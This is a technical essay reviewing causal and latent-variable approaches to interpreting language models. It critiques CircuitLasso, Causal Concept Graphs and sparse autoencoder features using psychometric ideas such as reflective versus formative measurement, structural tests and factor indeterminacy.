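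But researchers can only find out what the kernels are by intervening on the network or making assumptions. Park and colleagues consider existing frameworks better at expressing the assumptions needed to infer effects from observational data, and they do not present causal spaces as a replacement. Researchers using causal spaces would still have to divide the network's activations into components, because Park and colleagues define kernels for the separate components of a system. So *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is only partly right to suggest that causal spaces would free researchers from choosing variables in advance.

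### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, make no attempt to identify the true causal graph from recordings. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses regression as a cheap approximation. For each component j, it predicts the activation hⱼ from the activations of earlier components:

hⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼhᵢ + eⱼ.

The method chooses the weights w by minimising the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The second term is the Lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The remaining nonzero weights are the proposed edges of the circuit. The method keeps any weight from a later layer to an earlier one at zero, so layer order determines the direction of the edges.

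The equation resembles the structural part of an SEM, but Yin and colleagues call it a surrogate for the network's nonlinear computation. Running the same prompt twice gives exactly the same activations, so the term eⱼ is linearisation error rather than noise. They acknowledge that the regression may be missing important causes and that the errors may be correlated with the predictors. They therefore do not rely on theorems that would identify the true graph, and they warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They aim to find out which components influence which others.

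They argue that the penalty makes the result a conservative map of the strongest dependencies. The penalty removes weak edges, but it can't distinguish a causal link from a strong correlation that comes from a missing common cause or a near-duplicate of the true parent.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 synthetic tasks and the indirect object task, and compared the method with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one replaced the activation passing along each edge. EAP-ig is a more accurate version that averages gradients over several points. The main measure was the *structural Hamming distance*, which here counts the true edges that a method misses plus the false edges that it adds:

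| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean structural Hamming distance, 17 tasks | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 |
| Mean running time, 17 tasks | 16.3 s | 49.1 s | 33.7 s |
| False edges per synthetic task | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Missed edges per synthetic task | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Mean share of proposed edges that are true | 0.705 | 0.852 | 0.514 |
| Mean share of true edges found | 0.398 | 0.491 | 0.299 |

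CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig on the main measure and three times as fast. A nonlinear version had a slightly better distance of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, making it slower than EAP-ig on average.

These distances make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the circuits are so small. Thirteen of the 16 synthetic circuits have between two and four edges, and the average is 3.3. A method that always proposed an empty graph would have a mean distance of 3.3, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso and 2.2 for EAP-ig. Missed edges make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, and it found none of the true edges in four tasks, compared with one task for EAP-ig. The edges that CircuitLasso does propose are usually right, but the absence of an edge from its graph is weak evidence that two components are unconnected.

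Yin and colleagues then applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset in which linguists have marked sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. Each layer has 32,768 features, so the regression for one feature in layer 9 has that many candidate parents in layer 8 but only 8,551 sentences of data. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well, as with A and B.

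Many of the resulting edges are easy to interpret. For example, a concept of words ending in "-self" persists from layer 8 to layer 12. Other edges are suspicious, such as one connecting a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry." This is plausible, but they based it on the features' labels. To test it, they would have to change the hunger feature in GPT-2 and check whether the "-self" feature changes too.

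They also describe a path from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 as anti-causal, because people usually become hungry before they eat. But a network's internal order need not match the order of events in the world. The network may well use the word "ate" to infer hunger, so the order of those events isn't evidence against the edge.

The final step of the circuit is a classifier that the researchers fitted to GPT-2's features to predict whether a sentence is acceptable, so its weights don't show how GPT-2 chooses its next word. The classifier was right on 72.8% of test sentences, and a version with almost all of its weight removed by a heavy penalty was still right on 69.1%.

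Yin and colleagues tested features by removing them inside GPT-2, but they tested edges by setting weights to zero in the fitted equations. In the feature test, their circuit performed about as well as one from an intervention-based method, which is evidence that the selected features matter. The edge test shows only which weights matter in the fitted equations, so it can't confirm that the corresponding connections exist in GPT-2.

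### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, rely even more heavily on fitted equations. They trained an SAE with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, averaging the activations over each prompt. The prompts came from three reasoning benchmarks, with 300 examples from each. For each benchmark they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear SEM in which each feature depends on the others:

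ĉⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼcᵢ.

One penalty favours small weights, and another discourages cycles, in which a feature causes itself through a chain of others. The three graphs each have between 226 and 260 edges.

Meherab and colleagues created the Causal Fidelity Score to evaluate a graph. They choose 20 features with many outgoing edges, set each to zero and measure the average change in the features it points to. They divide this by the corresponding change for a randomly chosen feature, cap the ratio at 10 and average the results. The graphs scored 5.65 on average, compared with 1.03 for choosing features at random, 2.48 for choosing the most active features and 3.38 for choosing those with the highest variance.

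These numbers are less impressive than they look because the changes did not occur in GPT-2. The formula for the score replaces one feature's recorded activation with zero and recalculates the other features from the fitted equations. Since the prediction for feature j is a weighted sum, removing feature i changes it by exactly wᵢⱼcᵢ. If the weight is 0.5 and the feature's value is 2, the prediction changes by 1, whatever GPT-2 would have done. The score therefore measures the size of the graph's own weights multiplied by the activations, and could be calculated in the same way for data that didn't come from a neural network, such as a table of exam results.

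The comparison also favours the graphs. Meherab and colleagues use the fitted weights both to choose the influential features and to measure their influence, while the rival methods choose features without using the weights. A random feature often has no outgoing edges, so its effect is zero and the ratio rises to the cap. Comparing only with random features that have outgoing edges, as Meherab and colleagues suggest for future work, would make the denominators larger and could well lower the score, although they argue that the cap makes 5.65 a lower bound.

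Running the interventions in GPT-2 would expose a deeper problem. The SAE calculates all the features in a layer from the same activations, not from one another. Removing one feature's contribution at layer 12 affects later layers, but GPT-2 does not recalculate the other features at layer 12. One position in the text also cannot influence another within the same layer, since information moves between positions only on the way to later layers.

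The SAE itself can create dependencies between its features, because it keeps only the 13 largest on each prompt and a strong feature can push another out. These dependencies would disappear if the researchers used a different SAE. Any other edge between two features of layer 12 can only summarise a correlation, which might come from a shared cause in an earlier layer or from the choice of prompts.

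The directions of the arrows are no better supported. CircuitLasso takes them from the order of the layers, which can't be done within a single layer. Yin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Reisach and colleagues, which found that methods of this family can get directions right on artificial data just by exploiting differences in variance. Meherab and colleagues found that the score fell to 4.2 without the penalty on cycles, and took this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. The score isn't evidence of that, because it doesn't involve GPT-2. They do list the linear equations and the use of a single layer as limitations, and describe the graphs as partial evidence.

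### Do predictive features change the output?

Guo and colleagues compared both kinds of evidence in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted regressions that predict a model's confidence in the right answer from an SAE feature, and used them to predict the effect of removing the feature. They also predicted this effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activations change. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression in only 17–35%.

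The regression did worse than chance partly because it used features only at the last position of the prompt. If a feature was active only earlier in the prompt, the regression predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as predicting the wrong direction. Regressions that averaged over positions largely avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

One of their examples shows how misleading a strong association can be. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that their statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations much less, but raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates those results and isn't separate evidence.

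Gradients describe the effects of small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their usual maximum, the predictions were badly wrong for most features. A gradient is also a kind of interventional evidence, because computing it requires working backwards through the network's actual functions.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used eight datasets and varied the prompt layout and the order of the answers. Many predictive features tracked the layout, the topic or the letter of the right answer. The researchers filtered these out, then changed the remaining features one at a time inside the models.

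Changing these features in the question or the answer options moved the models' preferences more, and corrected more wrong answers, than changing randomly chosen active features. The selected features therefore had some causal influence. But few answers changed, and the same feature could push towards the right answer in one layout and away from it in another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context and are not the mechanism behind the errors. They also adapted an earlier method for detecting false answers, and 95.5% of the features it used failed their filter. The adapted method predicted errors, and changing its features moved the models' preferences even more, but this did not significantly increase the number of corrected answers.

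### Screening candidate edges

Fitting is most useful for deciding what to test. Two neighbouring layers with 32,768 features each have about a billion possible edges between them, far too many for separate interventions. A regression can reduce them to a list short enough to test. Yin and colleagues used a shortlist from CircuitLasso to find gender-related features in a classifier that predicts people's professions. CircuitLasso needs only recorded activations, with no backward passes, but its computation grows with the square of the number of features, so it does not always take less computation than a gradient method.

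A shortlist can omit true causes. On the synthetic InterpBench tasks, CircuitLasso found on average only 40% of a circuit's true edges, and interventions limited to its proposals would have missed the rest. If features A and B are near-duplicates but only A has an effect, the Lasso may keep B and drop A. A researcher who then tests only B will find no effect and may conclude that neither feature matters. It is safer to keep strongly correlated features together on the list and intervene on each in the network.

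## Are a network's features latent variables?

In a structural equation model, unmeasured latent variables cause the measured indicators. Researchers who fit such models to sparse autoencoder features often likewise treat each feature as a hidden cause of the network's activations.

### The case for the analogy

A network's activations vary together. For example, hundreds of units in a layer may shift when a text starts to discuss cooking, much as a good student does well on several tests. A few underlying variables would explain this more simply than millions of separate correlations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the activations often finds directions that people can interpret, although its training uses no concept labels. Its decoder also has the same form as a measurement equation.

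The idea is older than language models. Sparse coding describes each piece of data as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field applied this to natural images in 1996 and obtained elements much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, as Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. The elements could be interpreted as the hidden causes of the image.

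Causal representation learning makes the causal claim explicit. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe its starting point as an SCM over latent variables Z\*, together with an unknown function g\* that produces the data:

Z\*ⱼ = mⱼ(parents of Z\*ⱼ, εⱼ),  X = g\*(Z\*)

The aim is to recover the true latent variables Z\* from the observations X. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, assumes a causal graph among discrete latent variables and a second, sparse graph linking them to the observations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) seeks concepts that each correspond to one true latent variable, and presents this as a stronger foundation for interpretability than causal abstraction.

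Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, apply the whole scheme to language models. In its simplest form, their model is

xₜ = Azₜ

zₜ = Bzₜ₋₁ + Mzₜ + εₜ

Here xₜ is the activation vector at position t in one layer, and zₜ lists the concepts that supposedly generate it. B describes how concepts at one word affect those at the next, M describes effects between concepts at the same word, and ε is independent noise. Song and colleagues know that language models aren't linear, but they chose linear equations partly because existing methods work poorly with more than a few hundred concepts, and a language model needs thousands.

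However, a shared equation doesn't determine what the variables are. Li, Sun and colleagues put sparse coding and SAEs under the same objective, but they class its sparsity penalty as a generic constraint rather than a causal one. The penalty favours explanations with few active features but doesn't specify any causal relationships.

### Which way does the arrow point?

Psychologists call ability latent because no combination of test scores equals it. In the maths example, where the loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best weighted sum of the three scores accounts for only 77% of the variance in ability, and no reanalysis of the same scores can recover the rest. An SAE feature, by contrast, can be fully recovered from the activations, because the encoder computes it exactly from them.

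A network's "hidden" layers are hidden only in the sense that they lie between input and output. Anyone with the weights can read every unit's activation. The residual stream at all positions also determines everything the later layers compute, so no additional, unmeasured cause at that point is needed to explain what they compute.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) distinguish *formal* from *operational* latent variables. A formal latent variable is a symbol in the model's equations that stands for a cause of the indicators. An operational latent variable is the number that researchers calculate for each person, usually a weighted sum of scores. Borsboom et al. observe that there is nothing latent about this number. In an SAE, the decoder equation suggests a formal latent variable, but the encoder produces an operational one.

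Intervening on an activation can show whether a feature causes the activations or is computed from them. Suppose a toy SAE has one feature, z = ½h₁ + ½h₂, and the reconstruction (z, z). If both activations are 2, then z = 2 and the reconstruction is perfect. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers z to 1 and leaves h₂ at 2. If z were a cause of h₁ and h₂, overriding h₁ would have left z unchanged, just as changing one exam mark after the fact doesn't change a student's ability. Instead, z behaves like the student's total mark, which changes when any exam mark does.

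Changing z inside the SAE has no effect on the network at all, unless a researcher writes the reconstruction back into it. The order is then

h → z → ĥ → later layers.

In this altered network, z does cause the reconstruction ĥ that the later layers receive, but the original activations h still cause z.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of measurement. In *reflective* measurement, the latent variable causes its indicators. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, which leads people to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader." In *formative* measurement, the indicators determine the latent variable. For example, a pay rise improves somebody's socioeconomic status, not the other way round.

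Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, divides formative models into two kinds. In the first, causal indicators affect a variable that also has other causes, which the model groups into a disturbance term ζ. In the second, the variable is a composite, defined by a formula that combines the indicators.

| Model | Equation | Example | Result of dropping an indicator |
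|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | y = Λη + ε | Dominance and questionnaire answers | A less precise measure of the same variable |
| Causal indicators | η = γᵀx + ζ | Status, as affected by income, education and other things | One known cause joins the disturbance |
| Composite | c = wᵀx | An index that adds up income and education | A different variable |

An SAE feature is a composite passed through a nonlinearity. As Kruasom points out, a composite doesn't explain why its components vary together. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* (2018) traces composites to methods for summarising data in fewer dimensions. It also contrasts concepts that researchers assume exist in nature with designed artefacts. SAEs usually have more dimensions than the activations they encode, but their features are also products of design, chosen because they reconstruct those activations well.

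The decoder equation is therefore not evidence for an arrow from feature to activation. Features are composites, but they can still be real and useful, as an average temperature is.

### What the features leave over

Standard SEMs assume that the errors δ are uncorrelated with the latent variables, and simple factor models also assume that the errors are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE's reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, contains whatever part of h the features don't capture, whether or not the network's computation depends on it.

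Suppose a layer's activations are h = (3, 0.2) and an SAE reconstructs them as (3, 0). The squared error is 0.04, less than half a percent of the squared length of h. If a later unit computes max(0, 10h₂ − 1), its output is 1 on the original activations and 0 on the reconstruction. An error that adds little to the SAE's reconstruction loss may therefore change what later units compute.

Researchers allow for this when they intervene on features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps e as a separate term beside the SAE features in an experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers compute e on the original input and hold it fixed, so the model with SAEs inserted gives exactly the same outputs as before. To remove a feature, they set it to zero and leave e unchanged. If e contains a partial copy of the same concept, that copy remains, and the measured effect of the feature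 may be too small.

The error isn't independent of the features either. Consider a single feature with a direction of length 1, no decoder bias and a true value v. Training minimises

(v − z)² + λz,

so the best choice is z = v − λ/2 whenever v is larger than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true value of 3 becomes 2.8, which leaves an error of 0.2. When the concept is absent, v, z and the error are all zero. The error therefore rises and falls with the presence of the feature that is supposed to be independent of it. SAEs that keep the k largest entries instead of using this penalty avoid this particular bias, but their errors still depend on the same input as their features.

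Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that reconstruction loses information about the text. They discuss an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers fitted to sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers fitted to the original activations. This result would be expected if the features lose information and add none, but it doesn't show how much of the lost information the model uses.

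Another assumption concerns the activations themselves. Latent variable models rely on *local independence*, which means that the indicators are independent of each other once the latent variables are known. Nothing in an SAE's training encourages this. Compare two SAEs with the following errors on four inputs:

- (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1)
- (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1)

The squared error is 2 on every input in both cases, so training does not favor either SAE. But the errors of the two units are perfectly correlated in the top row and uncorrelated in the bottom one. A factor analyst would take the correlation in the top row as a sign that the model had missed a common cause.

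Local independence would prove little even if it held. If the features reconstructed the activations perfectly, every activation would be constant once the features were known, and constants are trivially independent. Borsboom and colleagues cite two similar warnings from statistics. For any three yes-or-no variables with a joint distribution, it is possible to construct a latent variable that makes them independent. And although coins have no ability, test answers generated by tossing them fit a standard model of ability perfectly.

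### A property of the text or a variable in the network

In this literature, "latent" can also mean either a property of the world that shaped the input, such as a writer's nationality or mood, or a variable that the network computes and then uses. An SAE feature can track such a property without being a variable that the network computes and uses.

A hypothetical model has two units. The unit h₁ is 1 if the text uses British spelling, such as "colour", and 0 otherwise. The unit h₂ is 1 if the text uses British vocabulary, such as "lorry", and 0 otherwise. Later layers use h₁ to choose between "colour" and "color", and h₂ to choose between "lorry" and "truck". No later component combines h₁ and h₂.

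Almost all the training texts come from British or American writers, so the units are nearly always (1, 1) or (0, 0). An SAE could reconstruct (1, 1) using two features, one for each unit, with a total activation of 2. It could also use a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the sparsity penalty favours the single feature. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate this feature will label it "British writer", and the label will predict its activation very well.

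When a Canadian writes about the colour of a truck, the units are (1, 0) and the feature is 0.71. For a text about the color of a lorry, the units are (0, 1) and the feature is again 0.71. The model continues the two texts with opposite spelling and vocabulary, so the feature can't be the variable that determines either. The SAE's reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) for both texts, so everything that distinguishes them is in the reconstruction error.

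Steering would not reveal the problem, because it changes both units at once. Setting the feature to zero on a British text moves the units from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the model switches to "color" and "truck", as expected from the label. A better test is to hold the feature constant and vary the units, as with the Canadian text and its mirror image.

The writer's nationality, however, is a real common cause of h₁ and h₂. It affects the text's spelling and vocabulary, which determine the activations of the two units. A reflective model with nationality as its latent variable would correctly explain the correlation. It would be wrong only if someone interpreted nationality as part of the network.

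By one influential standard, the feature even measures nationality. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. The standard doesn't require the network to use the result. Measurement alone is enough for some purposes. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding which concepts predict clicks on news headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and for such work it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the concepts when it chooses its next word.

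Researchers go wrong when they use evidence about when a feature activates to support a claim about what it causes. Tests of feature labels usually check whether a description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that passing such a test doesn't confirm the feature's causal role.

Several of the latent variable models above make more sense as models of the text than of the network. The matrix B in Song and colleagues' equations connects concepts at neighbouring positions in the same layer, but a transformer's activations in the same layer can't affect each other. These connections could summarise shared causes in earlier layers, but they are more naturally read as claims about language, for example that a mention of rain makes a mention of umbrellas more likely.

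Bhalla and colleagues treat a speaker's intentions, style and grammar as latent variables that jointly determine each word and that an SAE should recover. Since meaning usually changes more slowly than grammar, they reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train these to take similar values on adjacent words. On exam questions, the high-level features grouped words by subject, while the remaining features grouped them by part of speech. Classifiers also identified the subject more accurately from the high-level features than from the features of ordinary SAEs. This is good evidence that the high-level features track the topic of a text, though not that later layers use them.

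Their model also assumes that the activations are an invertible function of the speaker's latent variables, so that the activations determine the speaker's intent. This is a strong assumption, because a speaker can mean "Lovely weather" sincerely or sarcastically. If the preceding text is the same in both cases, so are the activations, and no feature can tell the two intents apart.

### Do latent variables exist?

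Psychologists argued about whether latent variables are real long before anyone trained an SAE. Borsboom and colleagues consider three positions. An operationalist holds that a latent variable is just the calculated score. A constructivist regards it as a useful fiction. A realist believes it exists whether or not anybody measures it.

They object that operationalism ties each variable to one test. If intelligence is just the score on items a and b, then the score on items b and c is a different variable, and nobody can ask whether the two tests measure the same thing. Under the equivalent view of SAEs, each SAE would define its own separate set of features. We could still compare two SAEs, but neither set of features could be incorrect.

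The possibility of error is also their main argument for realism. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Psychologists accept that Jane may still be more intelligent, and their models give the probability of such an error. This makes sense only if John and Jane have true levels of intelligence that their scores can misrepresent. Constructivists could settle for models that fit the data, but then they have to explain what they are estimating. In the maths example, ability alone fits the data equally well. If there is only one variable, the estimated correlation of 0.5 between ability and confidence has no meaning.

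Borsboom and colleagues conclude that realism is the natural reading of what researchers do with latent variable models, and they leave it to constructivists to supply another reading. They don't claim to have refuted constructivism, and they accept that no fitted model can prove that its latent variables exist.

By this argument, a realist about SAE features has to claim that a feature's value estimates something other than itself, such as the writer's nationality or a quantity that an earlier component computed. Only then can the value be wrong, because as a composite it is simply whatever the encoder defines it to be.

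Researchers also disagree about whether latent variables act as causes within individuals. A model fitted to a population explains why people differ from one another. It may support the claim that Einstein scored higher than John because Einstein was more intelligent. According to Borsboom and colleagues, this doesn't imply that intelligence acts as a cause inside Einstein, because the model doesn't describe how any one person produces an answer. Different people could even follow different models. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable must act within individuals if it is a cause at all. Replying in *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

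Loadings fitted to 10,000 prompts likewise describe how a network's activations differ between prompts, not what would happen on one prompt if something inside the network changed. Researchers can test that for each prompt by rerunning the network with one quantity altered. Psychologists have to rely on assumptions about how intelligence affects an individual's score, because they can't give the same person a different intelligence and repeat the test.

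### Correlation without a common cause

Some psychologists reject the common cause. In a network model of depression, insomnia causes tiredness, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and failing to concentrate causes worry, which leads to more insomnia. The symptoms occur together because they affect each other, and "depression" is a name for the whole pattern. Psychologists have proposed similar models of personality and intelligence.

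Data on correlations often can't decide between the two accounts, and for some models statisticians have proved an exact equivalence. The three maths tests show how easily this happens. Their correlations were 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, which fitted a single ability with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. But suppose there is no such ability, and the tests affect each other through practice:

test 2 = 0.56 × test 1 + error

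test 3 = 0.357 × test 1 + 0.220 × test 2 + error

The correlation between tests 1 and 3 is then 0.357 + 0.220 × 0.56 = 0.48, and the correlation between tests 2 and 3 is 0.357 × 0.56 + 0.220 = 0.42. The model fits the data perfectly without a latent variable.

The same equations could describe three neurons in successive layers, each of which affects the next. Someone who fitted a factor model to their activations would find a latent variable that doesn't exist. An intervention would reveal the mistake, because raising the first neuron by 1 would raise the second by 0.56. If the neurons had only a common cause, raising the first wouldn't change the second.

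Correlations between units in the same layer, by contrast, must come from something earlier in the computation. In that sense the reflective account must be right, but only because all the units depend on the same input. The architecture doesn't guarantee the more interesting claim that a *few* intermediate variables transmit most of the shared influence.

### A test of the common-cause reading

The claim that a latent variable transmits an influence has testable consequences, even if nobody can measure the variable. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the factor model. The *basic* version is the measurement equation alone, Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ. The *structural* version adds that outside causes reach the indicators Xᵢ only through the latent variable η, and that the indicators have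 no effects of their own. Researchers usually check the basic version and then assume the structural one.

If some treatment acts only through η, it can move the indicators only by moving η. A change of Δη changes each indicator by λᵢΔη on average, so for any two indicators

(change in Xᵢ) / λᵢ = (change in Xⱼ) / λⱼ.

With loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a treatment that raises the first indicator by 0.40 must have raised the latent variable by 0.40/0.8 = 0.5, so it must also raise the second indicator by 0.35 and the third by 0.30. Any other pattern refutes the structural version, however well the basic model fits. This result holds even if the indicators have no random error, which matters for a deterministic network. Similarly, if η alone affects an outcome, the differences in the indicators between people with and without that outcome must be proportional to the loadings.

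VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried this on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five items that fits a single factor well. Using answers from 12,135 Americans and records of who died in the following four years, they rejected the structural version (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). In an earlier analysis of the same survey, people who agreed with any of the first four items had been 15–28% less likely to die, depending on the item. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," the difference was only 2%. So satisfaction isn't connected with survival through a single variable that all five items reflect. They stress that the questionnaire may still be a useful summary.

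The indicators in a latent variable model can be units of a network as well as questionnaire items. Suppose there are three such units, with loadings estimated from their activations on many inputs. A researcher patches an earlier component, and the first unit's activation rises by 0.40. If the patch acts through a single variable, the other two should rise by 0.35 and 0.30. If the third unit rises by only 0.05, then either the patch also affects it by another route, or the units reflect more than one variable.

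The spelling and vocabulary units would fail such a test. They have equal loadings across texts because they almost always agree. But replacing "truck" with "lorry" in an American text changes the vocabulary unit h₂ from 0 to 1 and leaves the spelling unit h₁ at 0.

The change has to come from upstream, because adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations moves the units in proportion to that direction whatever the network does. Units that follow a ReLU can also fail merely because a unit that stays at zero won't respond to a small change in its cause, so it is safer to use values from before the nonlinearity.

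Estimated loadings could be wrong too, for example if the errors of different units are correlated. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer a second test that doesn't need loadings but compares at least three conditions. In a network, these could be an unpatched run and two different patches. If one patch moves the units by (0.40, 0.35, 0.30), another that acts through the same variable might move them by (0.80, 0.70, 0.60), but not by (0.80, 0.10, 0.60). Passing either test doesn't prove a common cause, since a different patch might still break the pattern.

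The other half of the structural version is that indicators have no effects of their own. This is false for the activations an SAE reads, because they are exactly what the later layers receive. A property of those activations can influence the output only through them, whereas a psychologist can suppose that ability affects a person's career other than through test scores.

### One value with many readers

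The analogy holds in one situation. An early component computes a value v, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural, and adds v times a direction d to the residual stream. Several later components read along d. Each receives v multiplied by a fixed weight, so v is a real common cause of what they compute. If three of them have weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, changing v by 0.5 changes their inputs by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.

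The value v is itself computed from earlier activations, so it is formative on one side and reflective on the other. Psychologists have a model for this combination, which they call MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". As Kruasom writes it,

η = γᵀx + ζ,  y = Λη + ε.

In the network, x represents the earlier activations, η represents v, and y represents the later activations. The function that computes v may well be nonlinear. If x includes all of the component's inputs, the disturbance ζ is zero. A variable can thus be a composite of earlier activations and a cause of later ones. The naive analogy mistakenly treats a feature as both a composite and a cause of the same activations.

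The loadings here come from the network's weights, not from a sample of inputs. This makes them more stable than the loadings of a psychological test, which Sühr and colleagues say researchers should check for every new population. But most transformers rescale the residual stream by an input-dependent amount before each component reads it, so the effect of v on a component can still vary somewhat.

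An SAE trained on the residual stream after this point may learn d as one of its directions, and the value of the corresponding feature is then an estimate of v. The estimate can be wrong. If v = 3 and another active feature has a direction at 120 degrees to d and a value of 1, projecting the activations onto d gives 3 − ½ = 2.5. Once a researcher has located the component that writes v, v is no longer latent, and they can find the error by recording v there. Psychologists cannot check an estimate of ability this way.

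The sum that Llama computes at layer 18 for questions about months may be such a variable. But Feucht and colleagues didn't trace which later components read it, so their experiments don't show whether many do or only one.

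## Can the features be recovered uniquely?

Suppose an early component of a network writes a value v along a direction d of the residual stream. A researcher who has only recorded activations doesn't know d. An SAE might learn d, or it might learn other directions that reconstruct the activations equally well. The XOR searches found many circuits for one behaviour, and the same problem can arise earlier, when the researcher identifies the variables.

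Two sets of features can differ in harmless ways. Li and colleagues call latent variables identifiable component by component if the learned variables match the true ones one to one. The order may differ, and each variable may be rescaled or transformed nonlinearly, as long as the transformation is invertible. Under a weaker standard, identifiability by blocks, a solution must separate groups of variables but may mix the variables within a group. Worse differences have three sources: the axes may be free to rotate, a latent variable's values may stay uncertain even when its loadings are known, and several sparse dictionaries may fit the same activations.

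### Rotating the axes

If the activations are an exact mixture of features, h = Wz, then for any invertible matrix R,

h = Wz = (WR)(R⁻¹z).

The directions WR and the features R⁻¹z produce exactly the same activations as W and z.

Take two uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, such as z₁ for plural and z₂ for past tense, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

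The new features are also uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so covariances can't distinguish the two pairs. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed, so are u₁ and u₂, and the recordings can't distinguish the pairs either. But if z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, u₁ is zero whenever u₂ is not. The turned features then depend on each other, which makes the original axes identifiable. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this difference to find the axes of a linear mixture.

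Factor analysts usually fix the axes by assumption. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) states that a model with m latent variables of variance 1 needs at least m² − m further restrictions, such as loadings fixed at zero. That minimum is 2 for two latent variables and 9,900 for a hundred. Psychologists can justify a few zeros because they designed the tests and know, for example, that a vocabulary test should not measure arithmetic. Nobody designed the units of a neural network layer to measure anything, so researchers rarely have a comparable reason to fix a loading at zero.

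The freedom to rotate is sometimes harmless. Llama encodes a number partly as a position on a circle, and any two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane describe that position equally well. The plane is the meaningful variable here, so a researcher needs only identifiability by blocks.

### Known loadings, unknown values

In the model of three maths tests, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the data fix the loadings up to sign. They still don't fix anybody's ability. Let â be the best weighted sum of the three scores and ρ its correlation with ability. For uncorrelated errors,

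ρ² = s/(1 + s), where s = Σ λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²).

Here s is 3.30 and ρ² is about 0.77. Now let t be any variable with a variance of 1 − ρ² that is unrelated to the scores, such as random numbers from a computer, and define

A = â + t,  B = â − t.

Both have a variance of ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and both correlate with the tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each satisfies every equation of the model, so each has an equal claim to be "ability". Their correlation with each other is

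ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1,

which is about 0.535. Louis Guttman proved in 1955 that this is the lowest correlation two valid versions can have. For a student whose best estimate is 0.5, a typical value of t is 0.48, which puts the student at 0.98 in one version and 0.02 in the other. If ρ² were 0.5, the two versions could be completely uncorrelated.

Psychologists have argued about this *factor indeterminacy* since the 1920s. The statistician David Bartholomew regarded it as ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved value, which researchers should report like any other uncertainty. Peeters agrees that they should report it but denies that this solves the problem. For example, the best estimates have a variance of only ρ², although ability has a variance of 1 in the model.

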